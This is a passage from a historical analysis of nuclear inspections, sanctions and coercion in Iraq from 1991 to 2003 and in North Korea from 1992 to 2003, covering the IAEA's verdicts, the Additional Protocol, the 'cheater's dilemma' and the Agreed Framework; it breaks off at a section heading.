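This embarrassed the inspectors, who had missed all of it despite exceptional powers, but it had less effect on the disarmament itself. The fuel needed for the crash programme had left Iraq eighteen months before they learned of the plan. The defection led inspectors to more hardware, including 17 tonnes of maraging steel, but by the IAEA's count they found only a small number of prohibited items after 1992. The inspectors had been much better at removing the means of making a bomb than at learning how close Iraq had come to making one.

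### The verdict of October 1997

In its October 1997 report the IAEA stated that it had no indication that:

- Iraq had ever succeeded in making a nuclear weapon;
- it had produced more than a few grams of weapons-usable material, all of which inspectors had removed;
- it had obtained such material elsewhere;
- it still had the physical means to produce useful amounts.

The IAEA now had what it called a "technically coherent picture" of the programme, and Iraq's latest declaration did not seriously contradict it. Further investigation was yielding less and less, so most of the staff would switch to monitoring.

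The IAEA did not fully clear Iraq, however. *The Implementation of United Nations Security Council Resolutions Relating to Iraq* (1998) repeats the main caveat that inspectors cannot prove the absence of things that are easy to hide, such as centrifuge parts, copies of weapons documents or design work on a computer. Inspectors would also struggle to detect a bomb programme if Iraq bought the uranium or plutonium ready-made. The October report left it to politicians to decide how much uncertainty was acceptable.

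Iraq's behaviour gave inspectors reasons for doubt. In 1997 officials denied that the intelligence service had helped to buy equipment for the programme. When inspectors produced documents showing that it had, the officials said its role had been so small that they had forgotten it. In May of that year Iraq mentioned a high-level committee, set up in 1991 to limit the damage from its breach of the NPT, but later insisted that it had never existed. According to a letter circulated by the UN Security Council (1997), the IAEA kept pursuing the matter because the committee might still have been directing concealment.

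In 1998, FAS listed many unresolved questions, from weapon design to missing components, and warned that Iraq lacked only the fissile material for a bomb. This conflicts with the IAEA's position less than it appears to, because the IAEA had claimed only that Iraq had no fissile material, the hardest part of a bomb to get, and could not make any.

Governments also pressed the IAEA over the report. Findlay recounts that the United States and the United Kingdom, worried that a favourable verdict would strengthen the case for lifting sanctions, sent their ambassadors to tell Blix to "stick to the facts". France, Russia and China wanted the IAEA to stop investigating the past and only monitor. Blix resisted both sides, although he suggested informally to Council members that they could declare the nuclear disarmament complete. They did not, and the export ban would have stayed even if they had,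 because lifting it also depended on UNSCOM's work. The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, reported that UNSCOM had found that same week that Iraq's account of its other weapons was incomplete and contained "significant inaccuracies", above all on biological weapons.

### What did the work

The bombing of early 1991 stopped Iraq from making more enriched uranium. Iraq had shut down the separators at Tarmiya in December 1990, and the damage prevented it from restarting them. Bombs also destroyed the plutonium laboratory at Tuwaitha. But much of the separation equipment survived, including what was on the trucks that the inspectors photographed. Al Atheer's main buildings stood until they were demolished in 1992, and the reactor fuel was intact. If the response had ended with the bombing, Iraq would still have had its scientists, hundreds of tonnes of natural uranium and nearly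 50 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

Evidence gathered after the 2003 invasion suggests that the inspectors dealt thoroughly with what the bombs had missed. The Iraq Survey Group, the US-led team that searched the country, found no stockpiles of banned weapons. It concluded in 2004 that Saddam Hussein had ended the nuclear programme in 1991 and that Iraq's ability to rebuild it had declined since then. In 2003 Mahdi Obeidi, the former head of the centrifuge programme, handed over parts and drawings buried in his Baghdad garden since the early 1990s. The IAEA had said that its inspectors might miss items of this kind.

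The Survey Group concluded that Saddam Hussein gave up the programme in 1991, but the inspections probably mattered at least as much as his decision. Iraq moved equipment around in the spring and summer of 1991 to save it, and kept the documents until 1995. A government that had simply lost interest would have had little reason to do either. Iraq more likely meant to wait until the inspectors left, and by the time it could have resumed work, it probably had too little left to do so.

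Iraq would not have admitted the inspectors without coercion, but the effect of force is harder to separate from that of sanctions. The July 1991 declaration came after the clash over the trucks, within months of a crushing defeat and with coalition forces still nearby. Fear of renewed attack probably mattered a lot then, but it seems to have mattered less later. In January 1993 the United States fired cruise missiles at an industrial complex near Baghdad that had made parts for the separators, and an inspection team that arrived the following week still could not get full answers about Iraq's suppliers. Iraq finally gave those answers after high-level talks that autumn, and accepted Resolution 715 in November.

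Sanctions are the more likely explanation for that change, because Iraq could not resume oil exports without accepting monitoring. The Survey Group also found that Saddam Hussein's main aim throughout the 1990s was to get sanctions lifted. Yet neither threats nor sanctions produced a full account of the programme. The largest disclosure came in 1995 because a member of the ruling family had fled, which no other government could have planned. Iraq had also secretly destroyed some of its weapons and equipment in 1991, so even its true statements were hard to check.

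### The origin of the Additional Protocol

For the IAEA, the worst part of the Iraqi case was that Iraq had done some of its secret work at Tuwaitha, where the agency's inspectors regularly visited the reactors. The inspectors had no routine right to enter the neighbouring buildings, and they did not think it was their job to look for undeclared plants. A 1997 article in the IAEA's bulletin called it an open question whether anyone would have detected the programme once the large separation plants were in full production.

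The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that finding hidden facilities probably mattered more than further small improvements to inspections at declared ones. North Korea's concealment of its plutonium production, which came to light in 1992, supported this conclusion. The Board first confirmed that the IAEA could use powers it already had, such as special inspections at undeclared sites. Wider powers needed a new legal agreement, and in May 1997 the Board approved the Model Additional Protocol. In the IAEA's *Statement To The Fifty-second Session Of The United Nations General Assembly*, Blix said that the protocol would give the inspection system "added teeth".

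Several provisions of the Additional Protocol would have made Iraq's programme harder to hide. A state with a Protocol has to describe every building on a nuclear site, report the manufacture of centrifuge parts and declare research on enrichment. Inspectors can visit such places at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they are already on the site, and wipe surfaces for traces of uranium, a technique that had proved useful in Iraq. They could have entered the buildings at Tuwaitha that housed the separators, but they would still have needed a tip from another government to find a secret site such as Rashdiya, which Iraq would not have declared.

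The Protocol does not let inspectors roam freely, seize documents or destroy equipment, powers that only a defeated country would accept. UNIDIR notes that none of the eight countries whose breaches reached the Board had a Protocol in force at the time. For Iraq, Romania and North Korea, this proves nothing because the Protocol did not yet exist. South Korea is better evidence of the Protocol's value, since its first declaration under the Protocol revealed the laser experiments.

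## Sanctions and force without a credible way out: Iraq, 1997 to 2003

By October 1997 the IAEA had a coherent account of Iraq's nuclear programme and had found no sign that the programme survived. The Security Council nevertheless kept the sanctions in place, US and British forces bombed Iraq in December 1998, and in March 2003 a US-led coalition invaded to remove weapons that Iraq no longer had. Iraq was partly to blame, because it had destroyed many of its weapons in secret and could not prove that it had done so. But the United States had announced that disarmament would not be enough to end the sanctions, so Iraq's leaders had little to gain from cooperating.

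### Weapons destroyed in secret

In a lecture at Oxford, the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer (2023) traced the problem to the spring of 1991. Iraq's weapons scientists wanted to declare everything, because they did not think they could hide programmes with thousands of employees. Hussein Kamel overruled them and decided to declare only what foreign governments already knew. Inspectors soon exposed the nuclear programme, but Iraq still had thousands of undeclared chemical weapons and some biological ones. Its security services burned them, blew them up or poured the chemicals into the ground, with no UN witnesses. Several officials later said independently that they had feared an attack if they admitted to more weapons.

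UNSCOM tried to match every warhead and batch of chemicals that Iraq had made or bought against what Iraq had used, surrendered or destroyed. Nobody could do this reliably for weapons that Iraq had already destroyed, especially as it had also destroyed many of the records. After his capture, Saddam Hussein conceded that it had been a mistake to destroy weapons without UN supervision. Asked whether it had also been a mistake not to disclose everything, he called it a very good question and did not answer.

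The secret destruction did less damage to the accounting for Iraq's nuclear program, because IAEA inspectors had supervised most of the destruction in that program. But lifting the export ban also depended on UNSCOM's accounting.

In 1992 UN inspectors privately told Washington and London that Iraq's weapons no longer threatened the region and that the remaining work was mostly accounting. But the CIA had already judged, in October 1991, that Iraq was obstructing inspectors mainly to preserve its options and only secondarily to hide past misdeeds. That judgment was reasonable at the time, because a few months earlier inspectors had photographed trucks full of nuclear equipment leaving a military camp. According to Braut-Hegghammer, however, the agency never seriously reconsidered it.

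### The cheater's dilemma

Braut-Hegghammer (2020), in *Cheater’s Dilemma*, asks how much a government that has already lied should reveal when neither disclosure nor denial will get sanctions lifted. In Iraq the dilemma worked like this:

1. Iraq concealed part of a programme, and inspectors found evidence of it.
2. If Iraq kept denying it, inspectors could not confirm that it had disarmed, so the sanctions continued and Iraq risked an attack.
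3. If Iraq admitted it, the admission proved that its earlier declarations were false. Inspectors reopened questions they had settled, and the sanctions continued anyway.
4. Officials therefore admitted only what inspectors could already prove. This left the next declaration incomplete too, and the cycle started again.

Iraq's leaders argued over this in the spring of 1995, when UNSCOM had strong evidence of a biological weapons programme. Tariq Aziz, the deputy prime minister, wanted to admit it so that France and Russia could press for sanctions relief. Kamel objected that Iraq had hidden the biological weapons inside its chemical declarations, and that a confession would reopen every file. As a compromise, Iraq admitted in July that it had produced biological agents in bulk but implausibly denied ever putting them into weapons.

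Kamel fled to Jordan the next month, and Iraq handed over the documents it had been hiding. Pauly (2025), in *Sanctions with Inspectors*, cites a review written after the invasion in which the CIA recognised the handover as a genuine attempt to come clean. In 1995, though, the handover had strengthened Iraq's reputation as a skilled deceiver. Even small admissions carried this risk. *Harrer on Iraqi WMD* (2020) quotes the example of a filament-winding machine, which can make centrifuge parts. Inspectors seemed to have forgotten about it, and declaring it would only have made them ask what else was missing.

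Braut-Hegghammer adds that Saddam Hussein had less control over his officials than outsiders assumed. When he ordered full cooperation, ministers spent hours pleading with their staff, some of whom still refused. Some employees hid documents at home, hoping to sell them or waiting for a new regime. Senior officials did not always believe Saddam when he said Iraq had no banned weapons. He and his ministers also kept asking whether any programmes were still active. Braut-Hegghammer thinks they were unsure what their own scientists were doing, though a foreign analyst might have taken the question for interest in restarting the programmes.

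Iraq's efforts to comply could look like concealment. Arms Control Wonk (2006) reproduces a 1996 order in which Iraq's intelligence chief told his staff to ensure that no equipment or research connected with banned weapons remained at their sites. The United States later intercepted similar instructions, and Secretary of State Colin Powell presented them to the Security Council in February 2003 as evidence of a cover-up. Iraqi records show that officials were worried that inspectors would find residue from a programme that had ended years before.

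### Bluff, or fear of a coup

The best-known rival explanation is that Saddam Hussein wanted Iran and other enemies to think he might still have the weapons. The historian Samuel Helfont traces the origins of this explanation in *The Iraq War's Intelligence Failures Are Still Misunderstood*, published in War on the Rocks. Saddam told the FBI under interrogation that he feared an Iranian invasion, and his interrogator concluded that he had deliberately kept up the doubt. An Iraqi general called this "deterrence by doubt", but later withdrew the claim and said that Western press reports had influenced him.

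Helfont reports that scholars have found no evidence in millions of pages of captured records that Iraq had a policy of bluffing to deter Iran, and Pauly found none either. Saddam Hussein recorded many of his meetings, so a deliberate bluff would probably have left some trace. In recordings from the late 1990s, he tells his closest colleagues that "we have nothing; not even one screw". Iraq had also been telling the world for a decade that it had no banned weapons, which is hard to reconcile with an attempt to frighten Iran.

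The idea has some basis. *Regime Strategic Intent*, part of the Iraq Survey Group's 2004 report, identifies Iran as the main reason Saddam Hussein hoped to rebuild his weapons after sanctions ended. But that hope is different from pretending to have weapons while sanctions were in place.

Another explanation, which Helfont credits to the scholar Gregory Koblentz, is that opening the Special Security Organization to inspectors might have shown Saddam Hussein's enemies how to overthrow him. The agency protected him against coups, and in 1991 he had also put it in charge of hiding weapons. After Kamel's defection, UNSCOM began investigating how Iraq had concealed its programmes, so it wanted access to the agency's staff, offices and files. US intelligence worked closely with UNSCOM and had backed a coup attempt in the mid-1990s.

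The records support this explanation well for 1996 to 1998, when many of the confrontations were over palaces and security sites. The explanation does not show why Iraq was so evasive about its biological weapons in early 1995, or why it left details out of its declarations in 2002, and the cheater's dilemma accounts for both better. The two explanations are compatible, and Braut-Hegghammer also found that Iraq was determined to keep its security services out of its declarations.

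### The United States rules out relief

In March 1997 US Secretary of State Madeleine Albright said the United States did not agree that sanctions should end if Iraq met its obligations on weapons of mass destruction. She called for a new government in Baghdad. The ceasefire terms had not required Saddam Hussein to leave office, but the United States could veto any decision to lift the export ban.

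Pauly argues that Braut-Hegghammer puts too much of the blame on Iraqi mismanagement. A threat works only if its target believes that complying will prevent the punishment, and Iraq's leaders increasingly doubted this. As early as August 1991, Saddam Hussein complained to his advisers that he had given up his weapons and got nothing in return, "not even a piece of bread". Braut-Hegghammer thinks Iraq's leaders kept hoping until Albright's speech, while Pauly believes most of them had given up by the end of 1995.

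Iklé's arithmetic changes when some of the punishment continues even after a state complies. If *C* is the harm a state suffers for defiance and *K* is the harm it still suffers after complying, only the difference, *C* − *K*, gives it a reason to comply. Iraq now expected sanctions either way, so the difference was mainly the risk of being bombed. Saddam Hussein described the choice to his advisers as "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors".

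American officials had reasons for their position, since Congress was hostile to any relief and the officials distrusted Saddam Hussein's long-term intentions. The Survey Group's findings suggest that this distrust was justified, but they support permanent monitoring, which the Council had already ordered, more than permanent sanctions. Still, nobody knows whether Iraq would have kept admitting inspectors once it could sell its oil freely.

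Cooperation broke down in 1998. In February Kofi Annan, the UN Secretary-General, negotiated a deal on access, but Iraq stopped cooperating with UNSCOM and the IAEA on 5 August. In October Congress passed the Iraq Liberation Act, which made the removal of Saddam Hussein's government official US policy. Iraq backed down in mid-November under threat of attack, then obstructed inspectors again. The UN withdrew the inspectors for their safety on 16 December, just before Operation Desert Fox, four days of American and British air strikes. Iraq then refused to let them back. Many accounts wrongly say that Iraq expelled them.

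The Washington Institute had argued earlier that year that only a credible threat of force kept the inspections going. Iraq's retreat in November supports this, but the inspections ended when the United States and Britain carried out the threat. Saddam Hussein had told his advisers to expect bombing and had decided to accept it. In January 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UNSCOM to plant listening devices in Iraq. The reports confirmed a long-standing Iraqi complaint and destroyed what support UNSCOM had left in the Security Council.

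### What the sanctions did to Iraqis

Before the sanctions, Iraq had imported about 70 per cent of its food and paid for imports by selling oil, which it could no longer do. MERIP's *The Public Health Impact of Sanctions* (2000) reports that annual national income per person fell from around $3,500 to under $700. War damage to power stations, water supplies and sewage plants worsened conditions. In April 1995 the Council offered to let Iraq sell limited amounts of oil to buy food and medicine, but Iraq at first refused, and the Oil-for-Food Programme began only in late 1996.

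The most famous figures on child deaths under sanctions were false. In 1999 Unicef and the Iraqi government surveyed 24,000 households in government-controlled areas. The results suggested that deaths among children under five had risen from 56 per 1,000 births in the late 1980s to 131 in the late 1990s. Unicef said half a million fewer children would have died if the progress of the 1980s had continued.

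Dyson and Cetorelli (2017), in *Changing views on child mortality and economic sanctions in Iraq*, compared the 1999 survey with three others from 2004, 2006 and 2011. All three later surveys put child mortality in the late 1990s at about 40 per 1,000 and show only a slight increase around 1991. Dyson and Cetorelli conclude that Saddam Hussein's government rigged the 1999 results to get the sanctions lifted. It had supplied the interviewers, and may have tampered with the data during the fieldwork or afterwards. An earlier survey in Baghdad had led to an estimate of 567,000 child deaths, but researchers who returned to the same families could not confirm many of the deaths reported.

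Even after this correction, the sanctions may have done serious harm. Income, diet and public services can collapse without a large rise in child deaths, and Iraq's food rationing probably prevented many such deaths. Child mortality fell much more slowly in Iraq than in Syria or Jordan, although the slower decline began in the early 1980s, before the sanctions. The false figures helped turn opinion against the sanctions in the 1990s, and the former British prime minister Tony Blair cited them in 2010 to justify the invasion.

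### Four years without inspectors

The Council took a year to agree on what to do next. Resolution 1284, of December 1999, replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), whose staff worked for the UN rather than being on loan from governments. It also allowed the Council to suspend the sanctions for 120 days at a time if Iraq first cooperated fully for 120 days. Each renewal needed the Council's agreement, so a single veto could bring the sanctions back. France, Russia and China abstained, and Iraq rejected the offer.

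Iraq also needed sanctions relief less than before, because it was smuggling oil and taking kickbacks on Oil-for-Food contracts. The Survey Group judged that by the end of 1999 Iraq was close to escaping the sanctions in practice. Yet it did not rebuild its weapons programmes in these years. Braut-Hegghammer describes scientists who proposed new weapons work and were told not to proceed because it would violate UN resolutions. The Survey Group found no written plan to restart the programmes. It inferred, largely from interviews with detained officials, that Saddam Hussein intended to restart them, but some of those officials had reasons to shift blame.

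### The inspectors return

The attacks of 11 September 2001 made the US government much less willing to tolerate uncertainty about Iraq. In November 2002 the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1441, which declared Iraq in "material breach" of its obligations, gave it a "final opportunity" to comply and warned of "serious consequences". Inspectors returned that month. On 7 December Iraq submitted a declaration of about 12,000 pages, saying it had no banned programmes.

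Iraq's caution again worked against it. Officials removed some historical details they had declared in the 1990s, fearing that these would be treated as new violations, and critics then accused Iraq of withholding information. Iraq was more open on the ground, where it told its staff to let inspectors in even without Iraqi escorts and let UNMOVIC destroy missiles that exceeded the permitted range by about 30 kilometres. Hans Blix, who now led UNMOVIC, thought Iraqi proposals could have settled the remaining questions within months.

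The IAEA made faster progress because the nuclear questions were narrower. On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei told the Council that inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. Washington had claimed that Iraq was buying aluminium tubes for centrifuges, but the IAEA concluded that they were probably for rockets. It also found that documents describing a uranium purchase from Niger were forgeries. Braut-Hegghammer says that Iraq had already investigated these claims and was frustrated that the IAEA took weeks to report on them. The agency could hardly have relied on Iraq's own findings, but by the time it reported, the invasion was less than two weeks away.

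The United States and Britain failed to win support for another resolution authorising force. They argued that the existing resolutions were enough, but many other governments disagreed. On 17 March President George W. Bush gave Saddam Hussein 48 hours to leave the country. According to Pauly, Bush had privately said that US troops would go in even if Saddam left. The invasion began on 20 March.

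Whether the inspections could have prevented the war depends on why the United States invaded. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (Stieb 2023) divides scholars into those who think the government mainly feared Iraqi weapons and links to terrorists, and those who think it mainly wanted to preserve and extend American power. *What Caused the Iraq War?* (Debs and Monteiro 2013) supports the first view. It argues that after 2001 Washington was ready to fight over even a small chance of an Iraqi bomb, and that inspections could not reduce this chance to zero. David Lake, replying on the blog Duck of Minerva, objects that US officials had no doubt that Iraq was developing weapons. On either account, inspectors were unlikely to change the decision by finding nothing.

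The threat of invasion got inspectors back into Iraq, which years of sanctions had failed to do. Pauly concedes that this is hard to reconcile with the argument about assurances, since Iraq had less reason than ever to expect a reward. But Iraq had no weapons programme left to surrender, and the United States had not decided on any inspection result that would lead it to call off the war.

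## Bargaining with a state that threatens to leave the treaty: North Korea, 1992 to 2003

North Korea, unlike Iraq, had something to gain by complying. The United States offered it oil, nuclear reactors and the prospect of normal relations. The United States had fewer alternatives than in Iraq, since North Korea had not recently lost a war, could devastate the South Korean capital, and could leave the NPT at three months' notice. The agreement the two countries signed in October 1994 stopped North Korea's plutonium production for eight years. It also postponed the inspection that had started the dispute, and that inspection never took place.

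### How inspectors caught the discrepancy

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985. The treaty required it to have a safeguards agreement in force within eighteen months, but it took more than six years. Fischer (1997), in *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA*, an extract from a history of the agency, describes the surprises in the country's first declaration, of 4 May 1992. Until then the IAEA had officially known only of a small Soviet-supplied research reactor and a test assembly. North Korea now listed a 5-megawatt reactor it had built itself at Yongbyon and two much larger ones under construction. It also listed a "radiochemical laboratory", which was actually a reprocessing plant, where chemists separate plutonium from used reactor fuel. It said it had used the plant only once, in 1990, on damaged fuel rods, and showed inspectors less than 100 grams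 of plutonium.

Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and of the waste from separating it. The longer fuel stays in a reactor, the larger the share of heavier isotopes in its plutonium. One of these isotopes decays into americium at a known rate. Reprocessing removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since then shows roughly when the plutonium was separated. If North Korea's account had been true, the plutonium and the waste would have matched each other and the fuel's recorded time in the reactor.

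In his April 1993 briefing to the Security Council, which the IAEA (1993) published, Hans Blix compared the samples of North Korea's plutonium and nuclear waste to two gloves from different pairs. The mismatch suggested that North Korea had plutonium it had not declared and waste that inspectors had not seen. The samples also suggested several rounds of reprocessing, but they could not show whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

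North Korea blamed errors in the agency's calculations. In a paper that the United Nations (1995) circulated, it added that its scientists had poured solution from a 1975 experiment into the waste tank. That might explain odd readings in the waste, but it would not explain why the waste matching the declared plutonium was missing.

The best way to settle the matter was to find the rest of the waste. Blix told the Council that a few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, but separating each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste. American satellite photographs showed two likely waste stores at Yongbyon. Two IAEA officials had visited one of them in September 1992, when their hosts described it as a single-storey military building. Photographs taken during its construction showed a lower floor, which landscaping had since hidden. The other was laid out like the waste store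 at Tuwaitha in Iraq. In the autumn of 1992, North Korea covered the Yongbyon site with earth, erased the road to it and planted trees.

### The special inspection and the threat to leave

Blix first asked for informal "visits" to the two sites, hoping that North Korea would find these easier to accept. When that failed, he formally requested a special inspection on 9 February 1993. It was the first the IAEA had sought at an undeclared site. North Korea replied that the sites were military, and objected that the agency was using information from a third party. Blix answered that a state could not exempt a site from inspection by placing military equipment on it.

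On 22 February Blix's staff showed the photographs to the Board in a closed session. According to Findlay, this was the first time the Board had seen US intelligence, and North Korea's ambassador called it fake. Brazil, China, India and Russia had been reluctant to order an inspection, but three days later the Board agreed without a vote that access was "essential and urgent". It asked Blix to report back within a month.

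North Korea announced on 12 March that it would withdraw from the NPT. Article X of the treaty lets a member withdraw with three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. North Korea cited American nuclear threats and the IAEA's alleged bias. It had already refused an inspection team because of a joint US and South Korean military exercise. *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) records Blix's reply that the safeguards agreement would remain in force until any withdrawal took effect.

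On 1 April the Board voted 28 to 2, with four abstentions, to find North Korea in non-compliance. China and Libya voted against. The Board also found that the IAEA could not verify that North Korea had diverted no nuclear material to weapons. Both findings rested on North Korea's refusal of access, so the Board did not have to decide how much plutonium was missing or what it was for.

In January 1992 the Security Council's members had declared that the spread of weapons of mass destruction threatened international peace, and that they would take "appropriate measures" over any violation the IAEA reported. When Blix asked for the Council's backing, its president issued a mild statement. The UN Security Council's *Resolution S/RES/825(1993)* (1993) followed on 11 May, passing by 13 votes to none with China and Pakistan abstaining. The resolution imposed no penalty and, because China opposed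 an outright demand, only "called upon" North Korea to comply.

The United States then negotiated with North Korea directly. On 11 June 1993, one day before the withdrawal was due to take effect, North Korea agreed to suspend it and to accept normal inspections at its seven declared sites. It kept obstructing those inspections for the next year.

### What each side could threaten in 1994

The crisis peaked over the fuel in the 5-megawatt reactor. One of the main questions was whether North Korea had removed some of the reactor's fuel in 1989 and secretly reprocessed it. By measuring rods from known positions in the core, inspectors could have worked out how long each had been there and whether North Korea had replaced any. In May 1994 North Korea unloaded the fuel so hastily and haphazardly that this became virtually impossible.

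The unloading also brought North Korea closer to a bomb. Dawn's *Clinton almost attacked N.Korea* quotes an article by William Perry, then US defence secretary, and a Pentagon colleague, who feared that North Korea would extract enough plutonium for about six weapons within months.

On 10 June the Board declared that North Korea was widening its non-compliance and suspended all technical assistance except medical aid. North Korea left the IAEA three days later, but the safeguards agreement stayed in force and two inspectors remained at Yongbyon.

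Washington was considering two harsher responses, one of which was sanctions. On 16 June it proposed that the Security Council impose them in stages of increasing severity. North Korea repeated its warning that sanctions would mean war. China could have vetoed the proposal, and had already voted against the Board's finding and weakened Resolution 825. The United States never put the proposal to a vote, so China did not have to decide whether to veto it.

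The other option was to bomb the reactor. Perry and his colleague had a detailed plan for an attack with precision-guided weapons, and were highly confident that it would not release radioactivity. They were much more worried about the war that would probably follow. The Week's *Pentagon documents reveal how America once planned for a nuclear war* reports an official estimate of 52,000 American military casualties in the first three months. South Korea's defence minister had told Perry in April that another war would leave his country "totally wiped out", according to a cable that the National Security Archive (2014) published. Bombing the reactor also could not have destroyed any plutonium that North Korea had already separated and hidden.

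Former US president Jimmy Carter went to Pyongyang in mid-June as a private citizen, though the White House had briefed him on its position. Kim Il Sung, North Korea's founder and leader, offered to freeze the nuclear programme and let the inspectors stay if the United States would hold another round of talks. He also asked for light-water reactors, a common type of power reactor that is less suited to making weapons material, and for assurances about his country's security.

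Anthony Lake, the national security adviser, told President Bill Clinton that much of the offer was not new (Clinton Presidential Library, 2026). North Korea had previously asked for reactors and diplomatic recognition in return for accepting safeguards. The freeze might be new, however, since only a week earlier North Korea had said it would permit no more inspections. The United States agreed to talks on condition that North Korea put no new fuel in the reactor, reprocessed no more of the old fuel and let the IAEA continue monitoring.

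On 22 June, Clinton announced in *Remarks and an Exchange With Reporters on North Korea* (1994) that North Korea had formally accepted. He also suspended the push for sanctions, a decision the Heritage Foundation's *Fixing Jimmy Carter's Mistakes* criticised as a reversal. The threat of sanctions, and perhaps of war, probably helps explain why Kim offered the freeze when he did. But he was also asking for things his government had wanted for some time, and the threats alone had not stopped it from unloading the reactor.

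### What the Agreed Framework exchanged

Kim died in July, but the talks resumed in August, and the two governments signed the Agreed Framework on 21 October 1994. They would carry out its terms in stages, with the largest concessions on both sides left until late.

| When | North Korea's part | The American part |
|---|---|---|
| From the start | Shut the 5-megawatt reactor and the reprocessing plant, stop building the two larger reactors, admit IAEA monitors and stay in the NPT | Arrange deliveries of heavy fuel oil, rising to 500,000 tonnes a year, and provide assurances against nuclear attack |
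| After significant progress on the new reactors, before delivery of their key nuclear parts | Comply fully with safeguards, including any steps the IAEA considered necessary to check the 1992 declaration | Deliver the key parts once North Korea had complied |
| On completion, with a target date of 2003 | Finish dismantling the frozen plants | Complete two light-water reactors of 1,000 megawatts each |

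Both governments also promised to ease trade restrictions and move towards diplomatic relations. They agreed to find a way to store the unloaded fuel and dispose of it without reprocessing it in North Korea.

An international consortium was to build the reactors for about $4 billion, with South Korea paying more than half. The reactors would need imported fuel, so North Korea would depend on foreign suppliers for much of its electricity. The oil was meant to replace the energy lost through the freeze. The Federation of American Scientists (1996) gives the initial delivery schedule as 50,000 tonnes of oil in the first three months and 150,000 in the first year.

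Resolving the original violation had to wait, because inspectors could not expect to see the two waste sites for at least five to seven years. ElBaradei complained that this put North Korea in an automatic state of non-compliance. The Security Council still accepted the arrangement, and in November 1994 it asked the IAEA to monitor the freeze.

In return the United States got a halt to plutonium production, which the NPT did not require. Even if North Korea had corrected its declaration and opened the waste sites, it could legally have gone on reprocessing and finished its larger reactors. As Fischer reads it, Washington could accept uncertainty about the plutonium North Korea already had, but not the production of more, even under safeguards.

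### What the freeze achieved

The frozen plants stayed shut until the end of 2002. The main gain was the plutonium that North Korea did not make. By Fischer's figures, the 50-megawatt reactor at Yongbyon was due for completion in 1995 and could have produced 40 to 50 kilograms a year. Operating from 1996 to 2002, it would have yielded 280 to 350 kilograms, or at least 35 significant quantities. This is an upper estimate, because it assumes that North Korea would have finished the reactor on time and run it at full capacity while its economy was collapsing. But even a tenth of that would have been enough for several bombs. The third reactor, of 200 megawatts, could have produced still more, and it was unfinished when inspectors returned in 2007.

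The freeze also kept the fuel rods unloaded in 1994 out of the reprocessing plant. An American team helped pack the rods into canisters at Yongbyon, and the IAEA monitored the canisters.

Both sides fell short on much of the rest. The agreement was not a treaty, and the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S.-North Korea Nuclear Accord of October 1994* stresses how much the Clinton administration depended on Congress to carry it out. By early 1996 the State Department was having serious trouble paying for the oil. The reactor project fell years behind, and neither reactor was close to completion by 2003. The two governments never established diplomatic relations. A 1998 State Department paper in the National Security Archive's documents made the easing of sanctions depend on progress with other security issues as well as the Framework.

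North Korea kept the plants shut but gave the IAEA little help in checking its 1992 declaration. The agency had sent North Korea a detailed paper on the information the country needed to preserve so that inspectors could check the declaration later. In 1997 an IAEA official told American congressional auditors that there had been no progress on this and that North Korea had "not fully accepted IAEA safeguards". Technical talks continued until November 2001 without settling any of the main questions.

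### The enrichment dispute and the end of the deal

In October 2002 the United States announced that North Korean officials, confronted with American evidence, had admitted to a secret uranium enrichment programme. North Korea later denied having made the admission. Enrichment would give North Korea a second route to a bomb. The United States, Japan and South Korea declared that the programme violated the Agreed Framework, the NPT and the safeguards agreement. The IAEA had not discovered the programme and had no part in announcing it.

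The Framework froze only the plutonium plants and did not mention enrichment. But it committed North Korea to carry out an earlier agreement with South Korea, in which both had renounced enrichment and reprocessing. Secret enrichment would therefore have broken the Framework, and failing to declare the uranium would also have broken the safeguards agreement.

It is less certain how far the programme had advanced by 2002. Findlay cites evidence in a 2011 IAEA report that Libya had imported a cylinder of North Korean uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich. This suggests that North Korea had an undeclared plant for making the gas before 2001. It supports the American charge of secret uranium work but does not prove that North Korea could enrich uranium in quantity at the time.

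The consortium suspended oil deliveries in November, and North Korea ended the freeze in December. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General* (2002) describes how North Korea disabled the agency's seals and cameras, and notes that inspectors still could not verify the 1992 declaration. North Korea then told the inspectors to leave and announced its withdrawal from the NPT, effective 11 January 2003.

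On 12 February the Board found North Korea "further in non-compliance" and reported it to the Security Council again. The Council could not agree on a response. It imposed its first sanctions on North Korea in October 2006, after the country tested a nuclear weapon.

### Can a state leave the treaty after breaking it?

Article X does not prevent a state from withdrawing while it is in breach. North Korea's safeguards agreement was to last only as long as the country belonged to the NPT, so a valid withdrawal would also end the inspectors' right of access. A government could therefore use its membership to obtain nuclear technology, conceal what it was doing, and leave when inspectors caught it. Goldschmidt proposed a second safeguards agreement that would survive withdrawal to close this gap.

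North Korea's status became harder to determine after it suspended its withdrawal from the treaty in June 1993. According to WISE International, an anti-nuclear group, Western governments considered North Korea still a member with all the usual duties. North Korea maintained that it had left and had merely suspended the effect of its departure so that it could talk to the United States. In a letter that the United Nations (1994) circulated, it claimed that this entitled it to limit inspections to maintaining the "continuity of safeguards", and argued that the chief American negotiator had accepted this by using the same phrase. The IAEA never agreed and treated the safeguards agreement as fully in force.

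In January 2003 North Korea claimed that only one day of its original notice remained. This was correct if suspending the notice had only paused the three-month notice period. If the suspension had cancelled the notice, North Korea had to give another three months' notice and was still a member when the Board met in February. The Board declared that the safeguards agreement "remains binding and in force". But the IAEA is not a party to the NPT and cannot decide who belongs to it, and the treaty's members have never formally settled North Korea's status.

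Even a valid withdrawal would not have excused the earlier violations, since a state remains responsible for breaches it committed while a treaty bound it. The Security Council could have acted on that basis in 1993 or 2003, or treated the withdrawal itself as a threat to peace. Because the Council did neither, North Korea faced few consequences for leaving, and the threat to leave became a bargaining tool that Iranian politicians have since adopted.

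### Did the deal reward cheating?

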